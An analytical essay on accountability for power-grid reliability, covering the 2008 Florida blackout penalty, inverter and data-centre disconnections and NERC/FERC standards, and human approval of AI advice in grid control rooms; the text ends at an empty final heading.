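When FRCC's investigators simulated the same loss of lines and generators without the long fault, frequency in the southeast fell only to 59.73 Hz, just above the main trigger for disconnecting customers. With the fault included but the automatic disconnections turned off, a different automatic scheme cut Florida off from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. The relays that blacked out some 632,000 customers therefore probably prevented something worse, and FPL had to answer for the conditions that made the disconnections necessary.

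### "Sole cause"

In a press release three days after the blackout, FPL (2008) called human error "the primary factor immediately responsible" and said the engineer had disabled both levels of protection without authorization, contrary to its standard procedures. It said it had so far found no sign of deficiencies in its maintenance procedures. But a press report quoted in NEI Nuclear Notes' *More on Last Week's Florida Power Outage* (2008) said FPL officials had described the engineer's failure to follow procedure as the sole cause. FPL's president, Armando Olivera, refused to name the engineer. The company suspended the engineer, according to Electrical Contractor's *FPL Cites Human Error as Cause of Florida Blackout* (2008).

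In its report that autumn, FRCC agreed that the engineer had gone against documented practice. But it also found that FPL had too few procedures for supervisors or the control room to approve such work. Nothing ensured that a dispatcher would tell the system operator when protection was out of service.

Older decisions also contributed to the blackout. In 2001 FPL studied a fault at Flagami and added some duplicate protection, but decided it did not need more around the large transformer linking the substation's two voltage levels. No industry standard required backup protection there, although FRCC counted at least three major disturbances in Florida since 2004 in which backup protection on such transformers had been an issue.

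FRCC was not neutral, because FPL held a large share of its membership and carried out its work as reliability coordinator under contract. On the day of the blackout, FPL's system operator was also the reliability coordinator for the whole region. FRCC's criticism of FPL's procedures is more believable because it had little reason to exaggerate, but its statement that its experts had identified no potential violations deserves less weight. FERC and NERC later alleged violations in seven groups of standards, from staff training to transmission planning.

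### What FPL paid and changed

FPL neither admitted the violations nor fought the case. Of the $25 million, $10 million went to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC. FPL could spend the remaining $5 million on reliability improvements beyond what the standards and the settlement already required. The Treasury and NERC would split any of that money FPL had not spent or committed within three years. The settlement barred FPL from recovering the penalty through its rates, and FPL (2009) said the money would come from shareholders. The penalty was about a sixth of one percent of its parent group's annual revenue.

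The required changes went well beyond switch testing. FPL had to:

- train control room staff on what its protection schemes could and could not do, and on the risk of taking them out of service
- train field engineers to get express permission from system operators before working on live equipment or its protection
- hire two more engineers to study the grid, and inspect switches of the same type
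- rewrite its emergency procedures, including those for fires in substations
- improve how its generators or customers' demand responded to changes in frequency
- set up a compliance hotline and make reliability count towards pay.

FPL also had to report every quarter and pass an independent audit after a year. Separately, it was adding duplicate protection to transformers at Flagami and eight similar substations.

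Two of the three voting commissioners supported the result but were unhappy with the order. Marc Spitzer pointed out that this was the first substantial reliability penalty for a serious outage, yet the order identified only the groups of standards that FPL had allegedly broken, not any individual standard. Philip Moeller agreed that future orders should explain how the facts fitted each standard. They were right to object, because a company reading the order could see what FPL had promised to do but not which of its failures had been illegal.

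FRCC also settled, and FERC approved the agreement in March 2010. Knowledge Problem's *Nerc, Ferc, and Frcc Agree on 2008 Florida Blackout* gives the penalty as $350,000.

FPL also owed its customers a refund under state law because it had burned more expensive fuel and bought power while its reactors were down. It accepted responsibility but proposed refunding only about $2.1 million, for the first eight hours, while the state's consumer advocate wanted $16.4 million. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Order Requiring Florida Power & Light Company to Refund Replacement Power Costs* (2010) set the refund at $13,854,054, which the commission expected to lower a customer's bill by about 14 cents a month for a year. The commission excluded 27 hours of costs for repairs to one reactor that FPL would have had to make at the next shutdown anyway. But it charged FPL for the whole delay at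 the other reactor, part of which came from a random relay failure, even though it had no evidence that FPL had run either reactor badly.

The refund was for expensive electricity, not for the blackout. It went to FPL customers, including those who had kept their power, but not to customers of other utilities who had lost theirs.

### What a system operator can lose

NERC fines registered entities, which do not include individual system operators, but an operator can lose their NERC certificate. The reliability standard PER-003 requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a valid certificate for the work. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it by completing training hours. An employer that assigns those shifts to someone without a certificate breaks the standard, so losing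 it permanently could end an operator's career.

NERC can suspend and eventually revoke an operator's certificate if the operator does not keep up the training. It can also discipline an operator for willful, gross or repeated violations of the standards or negligence on duty, for cheating in the exam, for lying to keep the certificate, and for crimes directly related to the job.

The law firm White & Case has summarized published PER-003 cases, which concern paperwork. An operator at JEA, Jacksonville's city-owned utility, did not pay an annual fee, so NERC's certification program suspended and then revoked her certificate. She kept working shifts without it. White & Case records this as a violation by JEA, which reported it. In another case, an operator had finished the 200 hours of training but had not formally renewed, and the regional entity judged the risk minimal. White & Case's *NERC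 Case Notes* also describe an Ohio utility that could not prove its staff were certified in time.

None of these operators lost a certificate over a bad decision on shift. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because NERC's duty to file penalties with FERC covers registered entities, not individual operators' certificates.

In Florida, FPL required its system operators to be certified but not its load dispatchers, and a field engineer did not need a certificate. Of the three, NERC could therefore easily have used its power over certificates to discipline only the system operator, who was the wrong person to discipline because the operator did not know that anyone had touched the protection. A 2007 review by FRCC and NERC had not identified the dispatchers' lack of certificates as a concern. After the blackout, FPL agreed to have all its dispatchers certified.

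### What an engineer can lose

US states license professional engineers. Applicants usually have to earn a degree, pass two exams and work under supervision for about four years. A state board can fine licensed engineers, or suspend or revoke their licences, for negligence or misconduct. Without a licence, an engineer generally cannot offer services to the public or put the official seal on plans.

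Many states exempt engineers from licensing if they work only for their own employer, and some of these exemptions specifically cover utilities. The usual justification is that the company already answers for the work. Exempt engineers may still hold a licence, but if they do not, the state board has no licence to revoke. The FPL settlement describes the company's field engineers as highly skilled and trained, with four-year degrees, but does not mention licences.

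A gas accident shows the risk of exempting utility work from a licensed engineer's approval. In September 2018, workers in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts replaced a gas main under a plan that left pressure sensors attached to the old pipe. As pressure in the old pipe fell, automatic regulators kept adding gas to the live network, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. The plan had not required a licensed engineer's approval, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, urged Massachusetts and about thirty other states to end the exemption for this kind of work. Massachusetts now requires a licensed engineer to approve gas projects that could endanger the public. A licensed engineer might also have missed the sensors, but would have had a personal reason to check for them.

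The employer is the main source of discipline for an exempt engineer. It can act much faster than a licensing board, as FPL's suspension of the engineer shows, but it also has an interest in the outcome. FPL suspended the engineer while telling the public that its own procedures looked sound.

### When the operator has to step in

Under the standards, the company has the duty to act in real time, and it does so through the operator on shift. TOP-001, the main standard for running a transmission network, requires the company, as the registered transmission operator, to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by giving Operating Instructions. The company therefore has to give its staff the authority to override automatic systems, and it may violate a standard if they do not use that authority.

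Suppose dispatch software pushes the flow on a power line past a limit that protects the wider grid from cascading failures. The company has at most 30 minutes to bring the flow back under the limit. If the operator sees the alarm but trusts the software to correct itself, and it doesn't, the company is in breach once the time runs out, even though the software caused the overload. But if a relay trips a power station in a fraction of a second, no operator has time to override it, so the company answers only for how it designed, set and maintained the relay.

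The Florida case falls between these two examples. Nobody could have stepped in during the 1.7 seconds of the fault, but someone could have in the 37 minutes before it. According to the settlement, the system operator, "unaware of the disabling of protection", neither assessed the change nor acted within 30 minutes. FERC did not link specific facts to specific standards, so it is unclear whether this was one of the alleged violations. If it was, the operator's ignorance did not excuse FPL, which was responsible for making sure the operator knew.

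Overriding automatic protection can also be a mistake. The protection at Flagami would very likely have contained the fault if the engineer had left it on. A rule that punished operators only for failing to intervene would encourage them to switch off working equipment.

### Should the company answer alone?

The best argument for holding the company responsible is that it could fix things the engineer could not. Firing the engineer would not have repaired the indicators on similar switches or taught dispatchers to ask what someone had disabled. The missing procedures that FRCC documented and the changes listed in the settlement support this argument. Florida's utility commission had already applied the same reasoning to FPL. When a Turkey Point reactor shut down in 1989 after its operators failed a federal exam, the commission blamed management because training was management's job. NERC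 has since put a similar duty into a reliability standard, *PER-005-2*, which requires companies to develop and run a training program for their system operators.

It is harder to show that the penalty itself produced the improvements. FPL changed its rules on disabling protection within three days. NERC (2008) sent three advisories to the whole industry that June, one of them about disabling relays, and by the end of October more than 500 people at 20 organizations in Florida had completed training and a test on the subject. These steps preceded the settlement by about a year. The threat of a penalty may have helped, but the embarrassment of blacking out much of Miami would have helped too.

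Another argument is that people speak more freely when they will not be punished for it. The dispatcher's admission that he had misunderstood the engineer was important to the case, and he might have kept quiet if he could have lost a licence over it. JEA could report its operator's lapse without exposing her to a fine. The argument is plausible, but neither example proves it, and the engineer's suspension shows that staff can suffer for a mistake even when regulators pursue only the company.

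The argument against relying on company penalties is that shareholders pay them, so they may not give anyone inside the company a reason to object to a risky plan. A licensed engineer can cite the licence as grounds for refusing to approve such a plan, while an engineer exempt from licensing who refuses may just seem difficult.

David Hoffman, a senior operator at Turkey Point, resigned on the day of the blackout after executives ordered the plant to restart both reactors within 12 hours, which Hoffman considered dangerous. FPL later sued Hoffman to recover a bonus, and Hoffman accused the company of trying to silence safety complaints, according to UPI (2009). FPL said the claims were self-interested and noted that the restart had taken a week. This is one disputed case, but it suggests that an employee may object without any threat of a fine and still suffer serious consequences. Protection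 from the employer might have helped Hoffman more than the threat of another penalty.

Individual penalties also tend to fall on the last person to operate the equipment. In Florida, that was the dispatcher, who opened the switch because the engineer asked. Such a penalty would be unfair to an operator who had only approved advice from AI software.

FPL was the right party to pay in 2009. Individual sanctions make more sense for people who hide a danger or knowingly ignore one, and NERC's rules on certificates already allow something similar. Those rules do not cover the engineers and managers who decide how automatic equipment will behave, and a state licence often does not either. The settlement required FPL to link pay to reliability, which at least gave some of those people at the company a stake in the result.

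## Inverters and data centres that disconnect by themselves

FPL paid in 2009 because it was already subject to NERC's standards. Since then, two kinds of equipment have begun to disconnect from the grid in very large amounts: inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines to the grid, and the backup power equipment in data centres. Many of their owners had no duty under the standards to prevent these disconnections.

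An inverter's response to a short circuit depends on its software, whereas a traditional generator is a heavy spinning machine whose response depends largely on physics. Most installed inverters track the grid's voltage within milliseconds and react almost instantly, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). Some are not programmed to support the grid during a disturbance, so they cut their output, stop for a moment or trip.

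### The Blue Cut fire and Odessa

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire east of Los Angeles caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. Relays cleared them normally, and the region's solar plants were still connected to the grid. But after one of the short circuits, those plants cut their output by almost 1,200 MW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

NERC's investigators traced about 700 MW of the loss to a measurement error. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave that the inverters used to calculate frequency. The inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped at once, although the grid's real frequency had barely moved. Most of the remaining loss came from "momentary cessation", in which an inverter stops producing while voltage is outside a set range and resumes when the voltage recovers.

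Planning studies had missed both problems. Planners normally use "positive-sequence" models, which treat the grid's three phases as one smooth average, so a distortion lasting a few thousandths of a second does not appear. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model can show the distortion because it calculates the voltage and current waves in tiny time steps, but it takes much longer to run and needs detailed information from the manufacturer. The simpler models could have represented momentary cessation, but planners generally did not know that the inverters behaved this way.

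The remedy for the measurement error was to make inverters wait before tripping on frequency, and it seems to have worked. When another California wildfire caused faults in October 2017, the false frequency trips did not happen again, but the grid still lost about 900 MW of solar output for other reasons, including momentary cessation and trips on brief high voltage.

The Odessa event of 4 June 2022 was larger. A fault at a power station in West Texas led to the loss of 2,555 MW, 1,711 MW of it from solar plants and the rest from conventional generators. This was close to 2,750 MW, the largest sudden loss the Texas grid was meant to withstand. The solar plants lost output for different reasons. Some inverters tripped on a brief surge of current or voltage. Others detected a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave and registered it as a disconnection from the grid. Again, positive-sequence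 models could not reproduce several of these causes.

NERC's *Request for Approval of Proposed Revisions to the Rules of Procedure* refers to eight disturbance reports, from Blue Cut to Odessa, and notes that each event revealed new performance problems. Fixing one setting after each event was too slow.

### Registering smaller plants

Some of the owners were registered with NERC, but the standards then in force mainly covered protective relay settings and did not directly require a plant to keep producing through a fault. Owners of smaller plants were not registered. NERC estimated that 16% of the inverter-based plants with a material effect on the grid were unregistered.

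In November 2022 FERC ordered NERC to plan how to register owners and operators of unregistered inverter-based plants. The existing criteria generally covered solar and wind plants above 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of capacity close to megawatts) connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC proposed a second category for owners and operators of inverter-based plants of at least 20 MVA connected at 60 kilovolts or more. Plants that share a connection count together, so an owner cannot avoid registration by dividing a 40 MVA project into four 10 MVA plants.

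NERC considered creating a new function for these companies but instead extended two existing ones, generator owner and generator operator, because the companies were already generating power. FERC approved the change in 2024, with registration due to finish by May 2026. NERC expected it to add about 491 owners and 310 operators. The definitions in NERC's glossary also had to match the new criteria. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* describes NERC's request to revise them in August 2025, more than a year after FERC approved the criteria.

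### Order No. 901

In Order No. 901, issued in October 2023, FERC told NERC to write inverter standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance. NERC had to deliver them in three batches.

The first batch contained the performance rules. PRC-029-1 requires inverter-based plants to "ride through" disturbances, which means staying connected and supporting the grid while voltage and frequency remain within specified limits. PRC-028-1 requires owners to install recorders, and PRC-030-1 requires them to investigate and correct unexpected changes in output. FERC has approved all three.

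Ten years after Blue Cut, the industry was still settling how the central requirement, the ride-through rule, should work. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026), a presentation from the regional entity for Texas, reports that a revised version of the rule passed its final ballot on 7 August 2026. Three days later, NERC published guidance on enforcement discretion for the original version.

FERC approved the second batch, on models, in February 2026. It distinguishes two checks that are easy to confuse:

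- Verification means comparing a model's structure and settings with the documents for the installed equipment.
- Validation means comparing the model's predictions with measurements of what happened.

Verification could detect a trip setting that the owner had entered wrongly. It might miss an inverter that calculated frequency badly, because the documents might describe how the manufacturer intended the calculation to work. Validation could detect this fault if somebody had recorded a suitable disturbance. Planning coordinators must also compare their models of the wider network with its real behaviour at least once every 24 months.

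The last batch, on planning and operational studies, was still going through NERC's process in August. By then, FERC had separately approved a standard on reporting inverter events.

### When data centres switch to backup

A data centre that leaves the grid causes the opposite imbalance. Generators keep producing power that nobody is using, so frequency and voltage rise.

On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The line's automatic controls kept reconnecting it, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each fault in less than a tenth of a second, but the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand from some 60 data centres.

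Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which use batteries to cover short dips in voltage. NERC found that some of these systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the computers to backup power until someone switched them back manually. This is a sensible way to protect computers from an unreliable supply, but many data centres switched to backup power after the same dips. The grid's voltage rose, and system operators had to bring it back down.

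No reliability standard applied to the data centres, and planners treated their demand as something to forecast. According to National Law Review, regulators had used load as an input to the reliability rules rather than regulating it directly, even though Section 215 covers "users" of the grid.

### An alert without penalties

In May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (NERC, 2026), sets out seven actions. It went to companies already on NERC's registry, such as transmission owners and planning coordinators, but not to data centres. Recipients had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report their progress by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for ignoring the actions themselves.

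Under the alert, planners should collect a data centre's expected demand and also find out how its UPSs and relays are set, when it will return to the grid, how quickly its demand can rise or fall, and what its computers are for. Training an AI model and mining cryptocurrency can produce different patterns of demand, so a site converted from one to the other may need a new study.

It also recommends tests before a new site enters service. Where possible, the transmission owner should test the site at full load and no load, and raise and lower the voltage by at least 10%, with the computers installed and running. A site could pass this voltage test and still disconnect in an event like the one in Virginia, where the voltage fell much further than 10% and the number of dips mattered as well as their depth.

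Under another action, planners should make sure that ordinary faults do not cause a loss of data centre load, excluding "customer-initiated load reductions". This exclusion usually covers a data centre that switches itself to backup power. Under the alert, planners should still study such reductions, and transmission owners should work with customers on riding through faults "where possible". But the alert gives the grid company no power to make a customer change its UPS settings.

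### FERC's deadline and the July 2026 event

On 16 July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit the first standards for data centres, and rules for registering the centres, by the end of the year, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC already planned to meet the year-end deadline, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable provided.

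Six days later, a fault in Dominion's Virginia territory caused data centres to cut their demand by about 3,800 MW, two and a half times the 2024 figure. Meier (2026) wrote in *NERC Computational Load Update*, an ERCOT presentation, that the fault "was cleared as expected". Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM called the event the largest of its kind in PJM's history and said it was considering ride-through requirements.

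NERC proposed two new kinds of registered entity. A Computational Load Owner owns and maintains a site used mainly for computing, and a Computational Load Operator runs it. Both would have to register if the site has a total connected load of at least 50 megawatts, supplied at 100 kilovolts or more.

NERC's April draft had set much lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) gives the figures behind the change. US data centres were expected to reach about 79,500 MW by the end of 2027. A 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of that, and the 75 MW threshold Texas already uses would cover 80%.

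Small sites can matter when they act together, so a 50 MW threshold may be less reasonable than these percentages suggest. The data centres that disconnected in Virginia in 2024 had an average demand of about 25 MW each. Some would still qualify, because the threshold applies to connected load and counts several buildings at one location as a single site, but others probably would not. The inverter rules use a threshold of 20 MVA because small plants had failed together.

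Walton (2026) reported in October, in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, that the standards had passed their final ballot. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. NERC's standards will not bind anyone until FERC approves them, which Brinckman had estimated would happen in the first quarter of 2027. Once they are binding, data centre companies will face what Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* calls a substantial risk of FERC enforcement.

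### Who must do what

The three new standards, CLO-001 to CLO-003, borrow heavily from existing ones. The table compares the August drafts with the rules for inverters.

| Task | Inverter-based plants | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a model | Plant owner | Site owner, at least every 13 months and after certain changes |
| Check the model | Owner verifies it against documents and validates it against measurements | Owner verifies it against the design and settings |
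| Study the effect on the grid | Planners | Planners, with the owner's cooperation |
| Record disturbances | Plant owner | Site owner for its circuit breakers; owner of the main transformer for faults and voltage |
| Ride through faults | Plant owner | No requirement yet |
| Investigate and correct unexpected disconnections | Plant owner | No requirement yet |

The drafts would require a data centre owner to produce a corrective action plan only for repairing a failed recorder. If a 200 MW site disconnected from the grid after a routine fault, its owner would have to hand over the recordings on request but could leave the UPS settings unchanged.

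Data centres must also follow Operating Instructions, and their operators must train staff to receive spoken ones. These requirements would help a system operator who needs a site to cut its demand or delay its return to the grid, but they would not stop a UPS that switches in a fraction of a second.

NERC started with these rules because it wanted requirements that it could finish in 2026, and it left out technical details that were still changing or might vary by region. Ride-through limits are also difficult to set without good models and recordings, and the trouble with PRC-029-1 supports some caution. But NERC gave inverters a ride-through rule before it finished the rules on their models, and for data centres it is leaving ride-through until later. A company will therefore be able to comply fully with the first standards even if its site behaves exactly as the Virginia sites did.

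NERC's working group has drafted a request for a standard on ride-through and on how quickly a site must return to normal demand. The group must decide how to treat sites that are already running or have signed connection agreements. Another request would require data centres to report unexpected disconnections, then find and correct the cause. Meier expected this work to continue into 2027 and warned that changes to NERC's process for writing standards might delay some of it.

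### The manufacturer outside the registry

In each of these events, software written by a manufacturer helped determine what the equipment did. NERC cannot penalise the manufacturer for it, because selling an inverter or a UPS does not make a company a user, owner or operator of the grid under Section 215. FERC accepted this limit in 2016, when it ordered a supply-chain cybersecurity standard. The standard could regulate how registered companies dealt with their suppliers but could not directly impose obligations on the suppliers.

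The plant owner therefore has to write the requirements it must meet into its purchase contract with the inverter manufacturer. Suppose an error in the inverter's code causes a 100 MW solar plant to trip during a fault that PRC-029-1 requires it to ride through. The owner must explain the trip, correct the problem and pay any penalty. It can recover money from the manufacturer only if the contract or general commercial law allows it, and it depends on the manufacturer to write a new version of the code. European product liability law can hold a software maker liable more directly.

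This arrangement has some merit because the owner chooses the equipment and often the settings, and the same inverter may work well at one site and badly at another. Regulators also have one company to question. If enough buyers demand inverters that ride through faults, manufacturers have a strong reason to make them.

A plant owner has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Afterwards it may depend on one manufacturer for twenty years or more, and the owner of a 20 MVA plant is a minor customer. The rules also treat each plant separately. If a coding error affects fifty plants, each owner has to investigate, although the manufacturer could have found the error for all of them.

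The new standard in FERC's February order requires owners of registered inverter-based plants to supply EMT models, but it exempts an older plant if the manufacturer no longer supports such a model. Six regional grid operators objected that the exemption would shift the modelling work to planners, who know less about the plants, and would give manufacturers less reason to maintain their models. They were also concerned that "older" meant any plant that began commercial operation before the standard took effect, which included plants still waiting to connect.

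NERC replied that the owners would have to build models themselves through expensive testing. This testing would deliberately stress their plants to show how they responded to large disturbances, and could itself endanger the grid. Planners could instead use generic models with settings from similar plants. FERC sided with NERC, but required owners to document that the manufacturer's support had ended. It also clarified that the exemption did not release new plants from any duty under a grid operator's tariff to supply a validated EMT model.

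NERC was right about plants whose manufacturers have gone out of business or abandoned a product, because a penalty would not produce a model that no longer exists. The grid operators had a better case on plants that have yet to be built. Owners of those plants can still insist on long-term support from manufacturers, and the exemption slightly reduces their incentive to do so. In both cases, owners can meet their duty to supply the model only if a company that NERC does not regulate cooperates.

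### Vouching for code after an update

An owner rarely sees the source code of its inverters. It can check the settings, review the manufacturer's documents, and compare the model with tests and recordings. Small tests are fairly easy, but nobody can safely stage a major grid fault at every plant, as NERC acknowledges in its argument about older plants. The owner therefore relies on the manufacturer's laboratory tests and model for the rare events that matter most, until a real one is recorded.

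NERC is trying to fill some of this gap with advice in two draft documents, neither of which binds manufacturers. Henry describes a draft guideline for manufacturers, owners and planners that covers inspecting a plant as built, monitoring it after it enters service, and retesting it periodically. In August 2026, NERC also published for comment a draft paper on validating equipment models.

Remote updates make the problem harder because they can change the equipment after all these checks. The rules for inverters don't require a regulator to approve each new version of the software, but the owner must tell its transmission planner about changes to the model or its settings. If the planning coordinator considers the update a "qualified change", the plant also needs a new study of its effect on the grid.

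An owner can fairly easily report an update that raises a voltage trip setting from 110% to 120%, because the setting appears in the model. But if an update changes how the inverter filters its voltage measurements, every visible setting may stay the same, and the owner might not learn that the model is now wrong unless the manufacturer tells them.

The August draft for data centres has the same weakness. Owners must show that the "configurable, site-specific parameters" of their models match the installed equipment. This requirement is fair, since a data centre company can know only so much about somebody else's product, but it doesn't cover the fixed logic inside a UPS.

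The draft also lets each planning coordinator define a qualified change, provided it publishes the definition. The May alert recommended including any change to the settings or configuration of a data centre's electrical equipment or computers. But that advice is voluntary, and there are 62 planning coordinators, according to FERC's February order. The same UPS update could therefore require a new study in one area but not in another.

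Owners can partly protect themselves through contracts that require notice before an update, a revised model with each version, and the right to return to the previous version. They can also refuse remote changes by default and try new software on a few inverters first. NERC's cybersecurity standards already require companies to check, at the most important facilities, that software comes from its supplier and that nobody has altered it. A faulty update from the manufacturer would still pass this check.

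## AI advice in control rooms: asking the operator to approve

In their own control rooms, grid companies are also introducing software that they cannot fully inspect. A machine-learning tool learns its responses from data or simulation, so a company cannot work out what the tool will recommend by reading a list of rules. A common safeguard is to have a system operator approve or refuse each action the tool recommends.

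NERC supported this approach in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, writing that the operator "should have the final input" on actions that AI generates. The paper is only guidance, so a company that lets an AI tool act alone does not break a reliability standard merely by ignoring that guidance. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems.

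NERC and FERC do not seem to have turned the advice into a rule since then. A FERC staff conference in July 2026 dealt partly with software, but the topics listed in *Docket No. AD10-12-017* are grid-enhancing technologies, load forecasting, and the efficiency of markets and planning. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expected companies to adopt it faster than anyone could write standards.

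NERC's white paper also included a survey with 47 responses. Even if each came from a different company, they would cover only a few percent of the companies on NERC's registry. The survey is best read as what part of the industry thought in 2024, before some of the best-known tools went into daily use.

### Why older automation runs without approval

AGC could not work if someone had to approve each action. If it adjusted a generator every four seconds, an operator would have to approve 10,800 adjustments to that generator in a 12-hour shift. These approvals are unnecessary because compliance with BAL-001 depends on the imbalance that remains after AGC acts. A remedial action scheme also acts without an operator's approval, but the reliability coordinator has approved its design in advance.

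Neither safeguard fits AI advice well. PRC-012-2 does not cover a tool that only makes recommendations, so its design review does not apply. The result of a single recommendation is also hard to measure. If an operator follows advice to switch a line and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the grid would have been fine anyway. The operator's approval therefore has to provide much of the assurance that a design review or performance test provides for older systems.

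Operator approval changes little about the registered entity's obligations. If an operator accepts a software recommendation and orders a switch opened at a substation, the order is still an Operating Instruction. The entity must still explain and correct any breach that follows, and may have to pay a penalty.

NERC warned in the white paper that operators can start approving AI advice out of habit, and that blame can shift to the operator who makes the decision. It left open how to allocate the legal risk. Under the existing rules, NERC would penalise the company, but an operator can lose their certificate for negligence on duty. The company could also discipline the operator. Its purchase contract would largely determine whether the vendor owed it anything.

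*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies about an AI assistant for control rooms, lists "Does AI follow NERC certification?" among the obstacles to using AI on the grid. The operator who approves a recommendation must be certified, but the software that narrowed the choice to two or three options needs no comparable certification.

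### What current tools may do

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has put a tool called GridOptions in its control room. The tool uses forecasts to find lines that will be overloaded within the next 24 hours, and suggests ways to reconnect circuits at substations to reroute power. Rerouting is cheap because it uses existing equipment. But the number of possible combinations is enormous, and the best one changes during the day, as *GridOptions tool real-world day-ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* explains.

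Operators using GridOptions make every decision and carry out all the switching themselves, according to *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025). The tool gives them several options, with evidence for and against each, because a single recommendation would invite a yes-or-no answer. Its developers call it AI, but it works by searching for a varied set of good solutions, so it may not be a machine-learning tool.

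All eight of TenneT's senior operators who used the tool took part in the evaluation. Each completed 11 small tasks, though some operators needed help. Their average trust score was a moderate 69 out of 100. When the researchers recorded three of them using the tool freely, the operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see exactly which switches to move, because they already knew. This was probably harmless, but the recordings would look the same if an operator had stopped checking out of habit.

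In California, CAISO uses AI to review planned outages. As the reliability coordinator for much of the West, it receives about 700 new requests a day to take power plants or transmission equipment out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, a senior vice president at the software's vendor, OATI, gives the most detailed account of the system. Every night the software, called Genie, analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, flags anomalies and writes a report. It also answers questions about operating procedures and monitors critical outages for new risks. CAISO's reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision.

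In July 2025, CAISO staff were testing Genie's four components one at a time because AI systems can invent things, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. CAISO's *2025 year in review* still called the project a pilot, but it was in production by the time OATI held a panel about it at a 2026 conference. Khuhro gives processing times but not how often the software misses a problem or reviewers overrule it.

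Someone at the panel asked how to test for missed events, and part of the answer was that people provide a second check. This works only if reviewers also examine requests that the software did not flag. Reviewing used to take about 40 hours of staff time per day of outages, or about three and a half minutes for each of 700 requests. The obvious way to save time is to concentrate on the flagged requests.

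Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has gone further and removed the approval step. Its "Optimizer Autopilot" predicts how much control energy (power used at short notice to correct imbalances) the grid will need, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that the tool at first only gave advice, but operators hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to increase its use. Between January and May 2025 a team put the fully automatic version into operation, and operators now check its results regularly instead of approving each activation.

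Steiner works in Swissgrid's communications department and gives no figures for savings or errors. But the task suits automation because the Optimizer, like AGC, makes frequent decisions whose combined result Swissgrid can measure, and an operator can step in if the imbalance grows. Switching lines at a substation gives the company far fewer results to learn from.

AI can also influence operators without recommending an action. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in current use, one that forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and one that detects unusual market prices. It describes real-time recommendations for operators as a possible addition. An operator who starts a power station because of a forecast relies on the model just as much as one who accepts a recommendation, but is not asked to approve the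 forecast. NERC's advice about AI-generated actions does not clearly cover this kind of reliance.

### Hours, minutes and seconds

Suppose that at 6 pm a tool like GridOptions predicts that a line rated at 500 MW will carry 540 MW at 2 pm the next day. It recommends a switching change that would reduce the flow to 470 MW. An operator might spend 10 minutes checking the predicted flows on nearby lines, 20 minutes running a separate study of what happens if one of those lines fails, and 10 minutes on the phone to a neighbouring grid company. These checks would take 40 minutes of the 20 hours available, so if the study reveals a problem, the operator has time to reject the recommendation and check several others.

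At the two-line power station, a generator must trip soon after one line fails. Suppose the limit is five seconds. If an AI tool takes one second to calculate its advice, the operator has four seconds to read it, decide whether it is right and press the button. That is too little time to check the advice carefully, so an operator who presses the button in time will be approving it unchecked.

The 2011 Southwest blackout falls between these examples. Suppose that two minutes after the Arizona line tripped, an AI tool had recommended disconnecting some San Diego customers to keep the rest supplied.

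| Action | Time left when the advice arrives | Time to carry it out | Time left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch circuits before tomorrow's overload | 20 hours | Perhaps 30 minutes | More than 19 hours |
| Disconnect some customers in San Diego, 2011 | 8 min 42 s | Up to 2 min 30 s | About 6 minutes |
| Trip a generator after a line fails | 5 seconds, less 1 for calculation | A fraction of a second | Less than 4 seconds |

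In six minutes, an operator could check one fact, such as the current at which the San Onofre scheme would act, but probably could not repeat the software's analysis of a network that several companies run. The operator would have had to rely largely on the software in deciding whether to black out thousands of homes, while believing, as CAISO's operators did, that there were 30 minutes to fix the problem.

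More decisions may move towards the bottom of this table. Data centres and other large loads can change their demand so quickly that they limit operators' ability to respond in real time, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, which summarises advice a NERC working group published in May 2026. For actions that take seconds, a company can have people approve the automatic response in advance or keep AI out of the action altogether. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence uses such as automatic protection may need a fallback and conditions for manual control. If the fallback has to act in seconds, it must also be automatic.

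### When the advice is wrong

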